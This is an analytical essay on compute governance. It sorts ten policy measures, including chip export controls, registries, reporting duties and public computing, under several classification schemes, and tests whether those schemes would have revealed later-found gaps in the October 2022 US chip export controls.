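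The two types of proposal differ in how much attention they give to hidden chips. Hidden chips account for 21 of the 66 entries in the studies of verification, but only 9 of the 54 in the plans for an agreement, and 6 of those 9 come from Scher and colleagues. Researchers who study verification have evidently thought about how to find hidden chips, but most of the plans don't cover it in any detail. So Koopmanschap and Barten seem right about the plans when it comes to hidden chips. Their case is weaker for new chips, which account for a third of the entries in the plans.

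Some entries are also debatable. The tables show no registry of chip locations and no policy for finding hidden chips under Al Ramiah and colleagues. But their paper proposes both a database of where each chip is in use and surprise inspections to look for hidden or diverted chips. Koopmanschap co-wrote both that paper and the one with the tables, so the blanks probably reflect a strict reading of the categories rather than an oversight.

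Koopmanschap and Barten also list each kind of policy under only one task. They put whistleblower programmes and staff interviews under hidden chips, although according to Baker and colleagues these can help with every task. Counting them under all three tasks would add nine entries to supervision and nine to new chips, which would support Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion.

Counting independent ways of performing each task would be better. Baker and colleagues group mechanisms into six "layers", such as security features on the chip, sensors attached from outside, and whistleblower programmes. A full layer has a mechanism for every task, and the layers tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip's security wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Two kinds of inspection, however, might both fail if the inspectors were badly trained.

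### Which task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires, so the threshold would have to fall. They say finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unworkable.

Supervision covers each chip, so a lower threshold makes it more expensive but still possible. Tracking new chips depends on few companies being able to make them, which is unlikely to change much in the next few years. A lower threshold makes hidden chips harder to find because a small facility looks more like an ordinary building, uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk about it. Deliberate concealment makes a facility of any size harder to find. If countries track new chips successfully, though, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

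Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to show how much is already known. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and about 15% to identified facilities. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

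These figures need some correction. According to Epoch AI, the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so they measure computing power, not the number of physical chips. The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which used a different base. It compared 13 large American sites with the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025.

The 15% figure is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The increase shows what more work with mostly public sources can find. The newer figure still doesn't measure what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Governments could also use intelligence and legal powers that a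 research group doesn't have.

Tracing a chip to an owner is limited evidence of who has it. Epoch AI estimates which companies own the chips, but not where the chips are. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says the total for China excludes smuggled chips, which may be numerous. A smuggled chip could therefore still be counted as belonging to a company that no longer has it.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a million H100-equivalents as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is also too high a limit to rule out much. It is close to the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2, which Epoch expected to remain about the largest data center until the second half of 2027. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 operations, the highest ban threshold in any of the eight proposals, in about 29 days.

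Their ranking of the tasks partly reflects their decision to assess only technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and sovereignty. They consider supervision and the tracking of new chips workable because, if all else fails, the authorities can cut the power or halt production, but they don't account for political resistance to either step. In a real negotiation, governments might refuse permanent foreign inspectors long before the threshold fell far enough for small hidden clusters to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that such barriers may take effect before the technical limits do.

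Supervision also gets harder if the agreement allows some work to continue. A reader commenting on the online summary *Is a pause enforceable* points out that some supporters of a pause would still permit inference with existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity, instead of just checking that the machines are off.

### A missing task

Although finding hidden chips is the weak point, Koopmanschap and Barten don't recommend concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. This fits poorly with the argument that improving anything but the weakest task would add little. If the search for small clusters can't be improved much, the remaining option is to keep the threshold from falling so far that small clusters matter.

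Scher and colleagues plan for this with an agreement that would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, because models could otherwise keep improving without larger training runs. Supervising chips can't reliably prevent such research, since some of it needs little compute. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as a subject for future work, but they don't include a task for slowing the fall of the threshold. An agreement meant to last for decades would probably need such a task.

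The three tasks are therefore complete only if the threshold is fixed, nobody can break the rule without a large amount of compute, and that compute comes from AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from all three tasks, but leave open whether someone could use this hardware to break the rule.

### Goals that need allocation

The scheme has no place for allocation. Chip factory subsidies and public computing don't perform any of the three tasks, and export controls appear only as a way of keeping new chips under supervision. The tasks, like Ansari's headings, also include nothing to offer countries in return for joining, because the goal is stated as if those with large amounts of compute had already joined. Baker and colleagues list participation as a separate challenge. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries by offering security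 and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If the goal included getting countries to join and stay, sharing compute could be a separate task.

If the goal were fair access, meaning that any researcher with a worthwhile project can get the compute it requires, whatever their institution can afford, the breakdown would be different. A researcher could miss out because no affordable capacity exists, because the selection process unfairly rejects the project, or because the researcher lacks the skills or data to use the compute. The tasks would then be to provide capacity, allocate it fairly and make it usable. Building a public supercomputer would accomplish only the first, and a hidden cluster would matter only if it used chips that researchers needed.

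## How do the same ten measures sort under each classification?

A public supercomputer performs one of the three tasks involved in providing fair access to compute, but none of the three involved in limiting training runs, so its classification depends on the scheme as much as on the machine. Sorting the ten test measures under seven schemes shows how often a measure's classification changes with the scheme and which categories stay empty.

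### The rules and the placements

The placements below are judgements made for this comparison, not published findings, and no second rater has checked them. They follow the authors of a scheme where those authors have placed a measure, unless the scheme's own definitions point elsewhere. Each scheme needs a rule:

- *Visibility, allocation and enforcement.* A measure goes under every capacity it adds to directly. Prevention counts as enforcement only if it serves a rule that exists apart from the measure.
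- *Monitoring, verification and enforcement.* A measure goes under its primary function. In *Beyond Training*, monitoring produces evidence, verification gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement intervenes.
- *Supply chain stage.* A measure goes under the stage of the company that has to comply, or the stage where the government spends money or prosecutes.
- *Supply and demand.* The pair has its economic meaning, crossed with whether the measure restricts or supports.
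- *Timing.* The event is the start of a training run, and the date is that of the action the measure requires.
- *Target.* The target is the fact that decides whether a rule applies, or that a check tries to establish. "Hardware" here includes clusters and chipmaking machines as well as chips.
- *Three tasks.* A measure goes under the task it helps to perform when the goal is to supervise all compute above a threshold.

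| Measure | Visibility, allocation, enforcement | Monitoring, verification, enforcement | Stage | Supply and demand | Timing | Target | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Allocation | Enforcement | Equipment | Restrictive supply | Before | Hardware, place | New chips |
| 2. Export controls on AI chips | Allocation | Enforcement | Sale | Restrictive supply | Before | Hardware, place, user, use | New chips |
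| 3. Subsidies for chip factories | Allocation | None | Fabrication | Supportive supply | Before | Place | None |
| 4. International chip registry | Visibility | Monitoring | Sale | None | Before | Hardware, user | New chips |
| 5. Limits on building data centers | Allocation | Enforcement | Data center | Restrictive supply | Before | Place | None |
| 6. Customer identity checks | Visibility, enforcement | Monitoring | Cloud rental | Restrictive demand | Before | User | Supervision |
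| 7. Reporting of clusters and training runs | Visibility | Monitoring | Data center, training run | None | Before, after | Hardware, use | Supervision, new chips |
| 8. Public computing for researchers | Allocation | None | Cloud rental | Supportive supply, supportive demand | Before | User, use | None |
| 9. Hardware limits on linking chips | Allocation, enforcement | Enforcement | Chip design | Restrictive supply | Before | Hardware | Supervision |
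| 10. Prosecution of chip smugglers | Enforcement | Enforcement | Sale | Restrictive supply, restrictive demand | After | None | New chips |

Ten measures and seven schemes give 70 combinations. The measure has exactly one place in 50 of them, more than one in 12, and none in eight. No measure has exactly one place under all seven schemes.

### Four hard placements

*Reporting* was the hardest to classify. Ansari puts it under enforcement, as part of "compute licensing and registration". But reporting is monitoring by the definitions in *Beyond Training*, because a report produces evidence without stopping anything. A licence that a regulator could refuse would be enforcement.

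Sorting by the three tasks raises a similar disagreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list the reporting of compute usage under new chips. That fits a report on a cluster, which helps a regulator track where chips have gone. But a notice about a training run lets the regulator see what a known facility is doing, which is supervision, so the measure belongs under both tasks. The case for also listing it under hidden chips is weaker. Existing chips do come under supervision when their owners declare them, but a company that is hiding a cluster won't report it.

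*Limits on building data centers* can be classified by purpose or by effect. New York's moratorium would fit neither set of functions by purpose, because it concerns electricity and water. Its effect is to change who has compute, which is allocation. Calling it enforcement is harder to justify, since a company that wants to build has broken no rule. But Ansari counts export controls as enforcement, and a Chinese company that wants to buy chips has broken no rule either, so the two measures should be classified together.

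The classification of *limits on linking chips* depends on their design. In one version that Ansari describes, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips could exchange less than 1 gigabyte of data per second with any chip outside a group authorised in advance. Deciding which groups to authorise is allocation, and the hardware enforces that decision. If a designer gave every chip slow links instead, the measure would count only as allocation because there would be no separate rule to enforce.

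*Prosecution* has no target of its own. Prosecutors act because somebody broke a rule, and past conduct is not among the four targets, although a court may need to establish which chips went where and to whom. Giving prosecution all the targets of the export controls it enforces would hide the difference between the two measures.

### What fits nowhere, what fits twice and what stays empty

| Scheme | Measures with no place | Measures with two or more places | Empty categories |
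|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility, allocation, enforcement | 0 | 2 | None of 3 |
| Monitoring, verification, enforcement | 2 | 0 | 1 of 3: verification |
| Supply chain stage | 0 | 1 | 3 of 10: memory and packaging, inference, retirement and second-hand sale |
| Supply and demand, restrictive and supportive | 2 | 2 | None of 4 |
| Timing | 0 | 1 | None of 2 |
| Target | 1 | 5 | None of 4 |
| Three tasks | 3 | 1 | 1 of 3: hidden chips |

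No scheme puts every measure in exactly one category, which Nickerson and his colleagues would require. Sorting by supply chain stage comes close. Only reporting falls under two stages, and it would not if reporting clusters and reporting training runs counted as separate measures. Across all the schemes, reporting accounts for four of the twelve multiple placements, so some of the overlap comes from the list of measures rather than from the schemes.

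Most of the measures that fit no category give people either compute or information. The ones that give compute don't fit under monitoring, verification and enforcement or under the three tasks, while the ones that give information don't fit under supply and demand.

Even broad categories can be empty. The ten measures fill all three functions in the visibility, allocation and enforcement classification, but in the monitoring, verification and enforcement classification they leave verification empty. Ansari's survey, which covers six of the ten measures, also puts none of them under verification. The classification by task has three broad categories too, and one of them is empty. A third of the categories are therefore empty in each of these last two classifications, slightly more than the three in ten for the much finer list of stages.

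The verification category is empty partly because of which ten measures were chosen. American officials already inspect some exported chips on site, and adding those inspections as an eleventh measure would fill the category. Counting the audits that Sastry and colleagues suggest for a registry as part of the registry would also fill it. Neither change would provide the independent check on developers' own compute figures that Ansari found missing.

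The hidden chips category isn't empty for lack of ideas, since Koopmanschap and Barten list eight kinds of policy for it. Satellites are the best understood. A cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. In one test they cite, software that looked for data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A cluster a tenth of that size has cooling units like those of a hotel or a supermarket, yet it could still cross the European threshold in less than a year. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation:

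10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

A satellite programme would therefore fill the category and still leave part of the task undone.

### Function crossed with stage

Crossing visibility, allocation and enforcement with the ten stages gives 30 cells. Whether an empty cell matters depends on the goal. The verdicts on empty cells, in italics, assume a regulator that wants to know about every training run above 10^25 operations and every deployment that uses that much compute, and to be able to stop any that break its rules.

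| Stage | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | *Not needed* | Equipment export controls | *Covered elsewhere* |
| Chip design | *Not needed* | Linking limits | Linking limits |
| Fabrication | *Covered elsewhere* | Factory subsidies | *Deliberate* |
| Memory and packaging | *Covered elsewhere* | *Covered elsewhere* | *Covered elsewhere* |
| Sale and resale | Chip registry | Chip export controls | Prosecution of smugglers |
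| Data center | Reporting of clusters | Construction limits | *Gap* |
| Cloud rental | Identity checks | Public computing | Identity checks |
| Training run | Reporting of training runs | *Impossible* | *Gap* |
| Inference | *Gap* | *Covered elsewhere* | *Gap* |
| Retirement and second-hand sale | *Covered elsewhere* | *Not needed* | *Covered elsewhere* |

The measures have 13 places in this grid and no two share a cell, so the other 17 cells are empty. The number of empty cells is therefore not evidence about policy.

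Only allocation at the training run is impossible, and only by definition, because somebody has already assigned the chips by the time a run starts. Taking them away would count as enforcement if the developer had broken a rule, and otherwise as a decision about who may rent chips.

Governments have deliberately not limited what chip factories may produce, because they are paying for more factories, so there is no limit to enforce. An agreement of the kind that Koopmanschap and Barten analyse would introduce one by halting production at any factory whose output nobody could track.

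*Covered elsewhere.* Eight cells are empty because a measure sits at another stage or outside the ten:

- Equipment, enforcement: prosecutors can charge people who smuggle chipmaking machines, although measure 10 names only chips.
- Fabrication, visibility: a registry would start at the factory.
- Memory, visibility: a registry of finished chips would include the memory inside them.
- Memory, allocation: American export controls already cover high-bandwidth memory.
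- Memory, enforcement: the same prosecutors can enforce those controls.
- Inference, allocation: researchers can use public computers to run models as well as to train them.
- Second-hand sale, visibility: a registry would follow a chip until its destruction.
- Second-hand sale, enforcement: export law doesn't stop applying to a chip because it is used.

Three cells do little for this goal and aren't needed. A register of chipmaking machines would help find secret factories, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no secret factory could make leading AI chips today. They expect this to change if much weaker chips become enough for a violation. Advance notice of new chip designs isn't needed because the regulator's threshold is measured in operations, whatever chip performs them. Redirecting old chips would not reveal or stop anything, though a government that wanted fair access might pass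 them on to universities.

The remaining four empty cells reflect two problems. One is that nobody can stop a run in a developer's own data center. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but Ansari notes that it has no control over chips on a developer's own premises. This problem leaves two cells empty, at the data center and at the training run, although a single power to shut down a facility would fill both.

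The other problem is inference, where no measure requires a report or gives a regulator the power to intervene. The raw information exists, since *Beyond Training* rates as deployable both counting the tokens for each request and counting the tokens a model uses while reasoning. For the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example, inference would reach 10^25 operations after 50 trillion tokens, and a provider that counts tokens would know roughly when that happened.

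Three of the 13 filled cells contain only proposals. These are the registry and both entries for linking limits. The American duty to report clusters is no longer in force, so the only remaining measure for visibility at the data center is inventory logs for some chips sent abroad. Under the laws in force in December 2026, that cell is close to being a fifth gap.

### A published grid of open problems

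*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses a grid to show researchers and funders where technical work could help. The grid sorts problems by six capacities and four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Two capacities apply to all targets at once: operationalization (turning goals into technical requirements) and ecosystem monitoring (following trends, risks and supply chains). The other four capacities give 16 cells containing 32 problem areas, eight of them about compute.

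| Capacity | Problem areas for compute | One open question |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Defining which chips and clusters matter for AI; classifying workloads | How efficiently can many small clusters train one model? |
| Access | Providing compute to people outside industry | How should administrators share out public computing time? |
| Verification | Checking where chips are; checking what they computed | How can an owner prove that a huge job was a climate simulation? |
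| Security | Security features in hardware; tamper-resistant hardware; enforcing limits on use | Can hardware prevent forbidden kinds of cluster? |

Only three or four of the ten test measures have an obvious place in this column. Public computing belongs under access, and linking limits belong under security. Export controls appear under security as an imprecise measure that better hardware might make more precise, and reporting appears under assessment as a measure that workload classification could assist. The grid covers only technical work, so it excludes factory subsidies, construction limits and prosecutions.

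Its headings still improve on "allocation" in one respect, because they separate giving people compute (access) from limiting its use (security). A government that only restricted compute would leave the access cell empty.

All 16 cells are full. The entries are unsolved problems, so a crowded cell is one where governments lack tools, which is almost the opposite of what a full cell means in the function-by-stage grid. The method also made empty cells unlikely, because Reuel and colleagues built the categories around problems they already knew. They drew up the capacities and problems together, added the targets after five experts had criticised a first version, and revised the result with more than 30 researchers and practitioners.

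Reuel and colleagues say that the capacities in their taxonomy are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". Workload classification, for example, is listed under assessment, but it also belongs under access, because it would help administrators check that researchers use public computers for their stated purposes, and under verification, because it would help owners prove that a large job had nothing to do with AI. Reuel and colleagues add that no single taxonomy of AI governance is correct, and that there is no ground truth against which to test theirs.

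The compute column also gives a reason to revisit one verdict above. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the American export controls of October 2022 but could still handle complex AI work, and it sold very well in China until the United States tightened the controls a year later. If the goal is to keep such chips from a rival, officials need to know what a new design can do before it goes on sale, so the gap is in visibility at the design stage rather than in the two inference cells.

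### A published grid of government instruments

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025, comes from an organisation of companies, civil society groups and others that works on free expression and privacy. It crosses five types of intervention with three stages (infrastructure, development and deployment), which makes 15 cells. Compute falls mostly under infrastructure:

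| Type of intervention | Examples for infrastructure |
|---|---|
| "Hard" governance: binding rules | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| "Soft" governance: non-binding standards and plans | The UK's AI Growth Zones, meant to speed up data center construction |
| Investment | Chip factory subsidies; Canada's fund for access to compute |
| Procurement and use | Chinese and Russian requirements to buy local chips for state projects |
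| Diffuse and informal intervention | Chinese officials urging companies to buy Chinese AI chips |

None of the seven schemes above sorts measures by the legal or financial instrument a government uses. Sorting the ten measures this way exposes a bias in the test set. Factory subsidies and public computing are investments, and the other eight are binding rules or would probably have to become binding to work. The set includes no soft governance, procurement or informal pressure.

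Informal pressure is missing because a compute measure is by definition a law, programme or technical proposal. Procurement is also missing, although the definition does not exclude it. A government that buys only domestic chips for its own data centers is acting on compute, and it may help a local chip industry as much as a subsidy would. The other schemes did not reveal this gap because a rule about what the state buys would have fitted into categories that already contained measures, such as allocation or supportive demand.

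The brief is meant to help officials and companies judge effects on human rights, so it has no category for what a measure does to compute. Its infrastructure stage also covers chips, data centers, cloud services, energy and data, so most of the ten supply chain stages share a single row.

Some of the 15 cells in the Global Network Initiative's classification have few examples, which doesn't always indicate a gap in governance. The cell for soft governance of infrastructure has examples only from the UK. The cell for procurement in model development has few because, the Initiative explains, governments usually buy finished models, which it counts under deployment. The categories also overlap. Local content rules appear under both hard governance and procurement, since they are binding rules about public purchases.

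### Why grids fill up with empty cells

Crossing two lists multiplies their lengths, while the number of measures stays the same. Adding verification as a fourth function, for example, would expand the function-by-stage grid from 30 cells to 40. All ten new cells would be empty, raising the number of empty cells from 17 to 27, but they would all reflect the same fact, that none of the ten measures is primarily a form of verification.

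Crossing all seven schemes would be absurd:

3 × 3 × 10 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 8,640 cells

If each measure fitted one combination of categories, 8,630 of the 8,640 combinations would be empty. Many could never be filled because their categories contradict each other, such as a measure that supports supply by prosecuting someone after a run. Dividing "after the start of the run" into "during the run" and "after the run" would raise the total to 12,960 combinations without adding a measure. That division may still be useful in a list sorted by timing alone, where it would show that only one of the ten measures, a late European notice, acts during a run.

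Each empty cell also creates work, because somebody has to find out why it is empty. In the function-by-stage grid, this meant checking 17 cells to find two problems, and a person with a different goal would have to check them again.

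## Which classification would have shown gaps that were found later?

The function-by-stage grid revealed two problems that governments may never treat as urgent. Gaps that are already known provide a firmer test of a classification. Three large ones were later found in the American chip export controls of October 2022. Chinese companies could rent chips they were no longer allowed to buy, resellers could pass chips on to China undetected, and Nvidia could sell chips designed to fall just under the limits. A classification that exposes gaps should have had an empty category for at least some of these.

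### The scoring rule

It is easy to find a category for a gap once the gap is known, so the scoring rule has to come before the cases. The goal is the one that Morrison Foerster attributes to the controls, which is to limit the ability of companies headquartered in China to get the compute for leading AI models. A scheme gets credit for a gap if it meets two conditions:

- The activity that stayed open falls under one of the scheme's categories, as drawn for the comparison of the ten measures.
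- That category held no American measure serving the goal on October 21, 2022, when the licence requirement for chips took effect. A weak measure still counts as a measure.

Five such measures were in force that day:

- licence requirements for AI chips going to China, with extra restrictions on supercomputers and on 28 named Chinese organisations
- licence requirements for chipmaking equipment
- the shipment details that exporters file with the government
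- on-site inspections of exported goods
- penalties for breaking export law

The last three are older than the chip controls and apply to many kinds of exports. Factory subsidies and public supercomputers don't count because they serve other goals.

### Renting instead of buying

The October 2022 rule required a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China, but not to rent out time on the same chip in Malaysia. This followed from the view of cloud computing that BIS had held since 2009. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated software similarly, so letting foreigners use a program on an American server did not count as an export if they couldn't download it.

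Anyone who had read the 2009 opinion could therefore have predicted the gap. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions, was renting Nvidia chips. BIS asked for public comments on cloud access that October. The House passed a bill on the subject in September 2024, but it did not become law.

The rule that began to close the gap took effect on November 19, 2026, just over four years after the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

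The rule also applies when a data center starts serving a Chinese customer with chips it already has, even if somebody else imported them. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the cut-off have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The terms may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 19. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

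Part of the gap remains open. Customers below the cut-off need no licence under the data center rule. Chips that never leave the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security aimed it at data centers in third countries. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, deals with American cloud providers. But according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow them to report suspected misuse without requiring them to.

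Congress may go further in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a move to add three export control bills to it was under way by July. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on remote access. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled support for the bills on December 3. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text.

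### Losing track after the sale

The October 2022 rule forbade resale to China, because American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country. But there was no routine way to establish where a chip was after the first sale. The gap is therefore in checking, and the forbidden resales are a case of weak coverage.

Chips are hard to trace because of how Nvidia sells them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell mainly to resellers, and there are many small resellers around the world. Tracing a chip through several of these companies could require records from several countries.

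Reporters had found traders in Shenzhen selling restricted Nvidia chips in small numbers by the middle of 2023. The Super Micro case suggested a much larger trade. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, in a scheme that allegedly began around October 2023. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. If all of it had been servers with eight chips each, at an assumed $300,000 per server, it would come to about 67,000 chips:

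$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 × 8 ≈ 67,000

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, Sun misled a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025. The government therefore had a check in place, but the defendants allegedly used deception to get past it.

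Other cases followed. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that a Californian company owner was arrested in a separate case. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over diverted chips, has begun an internal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

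The main proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, another of the three bills attached to the defence package. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill's requirement could be met through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

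Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to make location checks compulsory. If Congress enacted that version in December 2026, the checks might not become compulsory until December 2027, more than five years after the chip controls took effect. Chips already abroad would need checks only if someone moved them again.

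### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The October 2022 limits combined two numbers. One was a performance score, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits:

licence needed if score ≥ 4,800 **and** link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

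So a seller could avoid the requirement by staying below either number. Nvidia kept the performance of its A100 and H100 and slowed their links:

| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Above both limits of October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the score in the rule and needed no licence. Slow links matter most in large training runs, but a reduction to 400 cost buyers little even there. Suppose that in each step of training, a chip calculates for 100 milliseconds and then exchanges 10 gigabytes with its neighbours:

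A100: 100 + 10 ÷ 600 × 1,000 ≈ 117 milliseconds

A800: 100 + 10 ÷ 400 × 1,000 = 125 milliseconds

The A800 would be about 7% slower. The slowdown grows if the chips exchange more data, and shrinks if they can calculate while exchanging it. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software adapted to the chips' slower links.

Nvidia was open about these chips. The A800 became public in November 2022, within weeks of the rule, and the H800 in March 2023. The revision that BIS announced on October 17, 2023 dropped the link limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also covered chips with scores of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, so that sellers couldn't replace one large chip with several small ones.

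Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, also fell just below the revised limits. BIS had created a lower tier of restricted chips, which began at a score of 2,400 for chips as densely packed as the H20, and the H20 scored 2,368. The revision set no limit on memory bandwidth, which helps with inference, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented that summer.

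In late 2026 the A800 and H800 still need licences for China, but American policy has loosened for stronger chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case review of chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller gains less by designing a chip to fit under these limits than it did in 2022, because it still has to apply for a licence. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under such licences, according to Faisal, though it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

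### Three credits out of 24

The table gives the results of the scoring rule for the seven schemes and the function-by-stage grid. Each entry shows which category the open activity belongs to and whether that category held a measure in October 2022.

| Scheme | Remote access | Diversion after sale | A800 and H800 | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility, allocation, enforcement | Allocation: full | Visibility: full | Allocation: full | 0 |
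| Monitoring, verification, enforcement | Enforcement: full | Verification: full | Enforcement: full | 0 |
| Supply chain stage | Cloud rental: **empty** | Sale: full | Sale: full | 1 |
| Supply and demand, restrictive and supportive | Restrictive demand: full | Restrictive supply: full | Restrictive supply: full | 0 |
| Timing | Before the run: full | Before the run: full | Before the run: full | 0 |
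| Target | User: full | Place: full | Hardware: full | 0 |
| Three tasks | Supervision: **empty** | New chips: full | New chips: full | 1 |
| Function by stage | Allocation at cloud rental: **empty** | Visibility at sale: full | Allocation at sale: full | 1 |

Sorting by stage would have shown the remote access gap because renting is a separate stage, where the United States had no restriction. It would have missed diversion, which happens at the sale stage, where most of the rules already were. The grid of function by stage would have shown the remote access gap for the same reason.

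Sorting measures by target helps describe both gaps but would not have revealed them. Renting was possible because the controls mostly depended on where a chip was going and depended little on who would use it. Yet the user category would not have been empty, because restrictions on 28 organisations count as an entry just as a rule covering every Chinese company would. The place category also had entries, the licence requirement and some inspections, although neither could show where most chips ended up.

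The credit for the three tasks is the most doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten derived the tasks from a limit on training runs, so supervision has to be reinterpreted here as ensuring that known data centers don't serve the wrong customers. Export inspections don't fill that category, because they check where chips are, not whom a data center serves. But the scheme also gives each task a criterion for success, an advantage that the scoring rule doesn't count. Nobody in 2022 could have shown that all new chips were reaching known facilities, so an analyst who applied the criterion would have noticed the diversion problem even though its category looked full.

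None of the schemes would have revealed the gap that let the A800 and H800 be sold. AI chip sales were the most obviously regulated activity, and the fault lay in the rule's thresholds and in the requirement that a chip meet both. Filling the grid's empty cell for visibility at the design stage might have told officials about the A800 in advance, but it would not have given them a better limit, and they left the existing one in place for eleven months after they knew about the chip in November 2022.

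### Hindsight and the small number of cases

The scores depend heavily on the list of measures. If the filings, inspections and penalties were left out because Congress didn't create them for AI chips, both sets of functions and the grid would also get credit for showing diversion. If public supercomputers were counted, the stage sort and the grid would lose their credit for showing remote access, since American laboratories were already giving researchers time on such machines. A programme for American scientists would then have hidden the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

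An analyst can also adjust categories to fit a known gap. A list of stages that treated cloud rental as part of the data center stage would not have shown the cloud rental gap, because inspections already filled that stage. Splitting the sale stage into "first sale" and "location after resale" would show the diversion gap, because the second category would be nearly empty. Both lists are reasonable, and someone who knows which gaps were found later will naturally prefer the one that shows them.

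Ansari's conditions for successful export controls show how strong this effect can be. Two of them match remote access and diversion almost exactly, but Ansari published them in April 2026, when both gaps were common knowledge. Most of the other schemes are also newer than the gaps. The scores therefore show what someone could have found with each scheme in 2022 if it had existed, but not that anyone would have used it that way.

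A scheme with many empty categories can also score by luck. The five measures occupy at most four of the ten stages: equipment, fabrication, sale and data center. If three gaps fell on stages at random, the chance that at least one would land on an empty stage would be:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

Gaps don't occur at random, since companies look for ways around the rules they face. Still, the list of stages deserves little credit for showing one gap that was found later, because it had at least five other empty categories that would have needed checking. Visibility, allocation and enforcement had no empty categories, so that scheme could not have shown any gaps this way.

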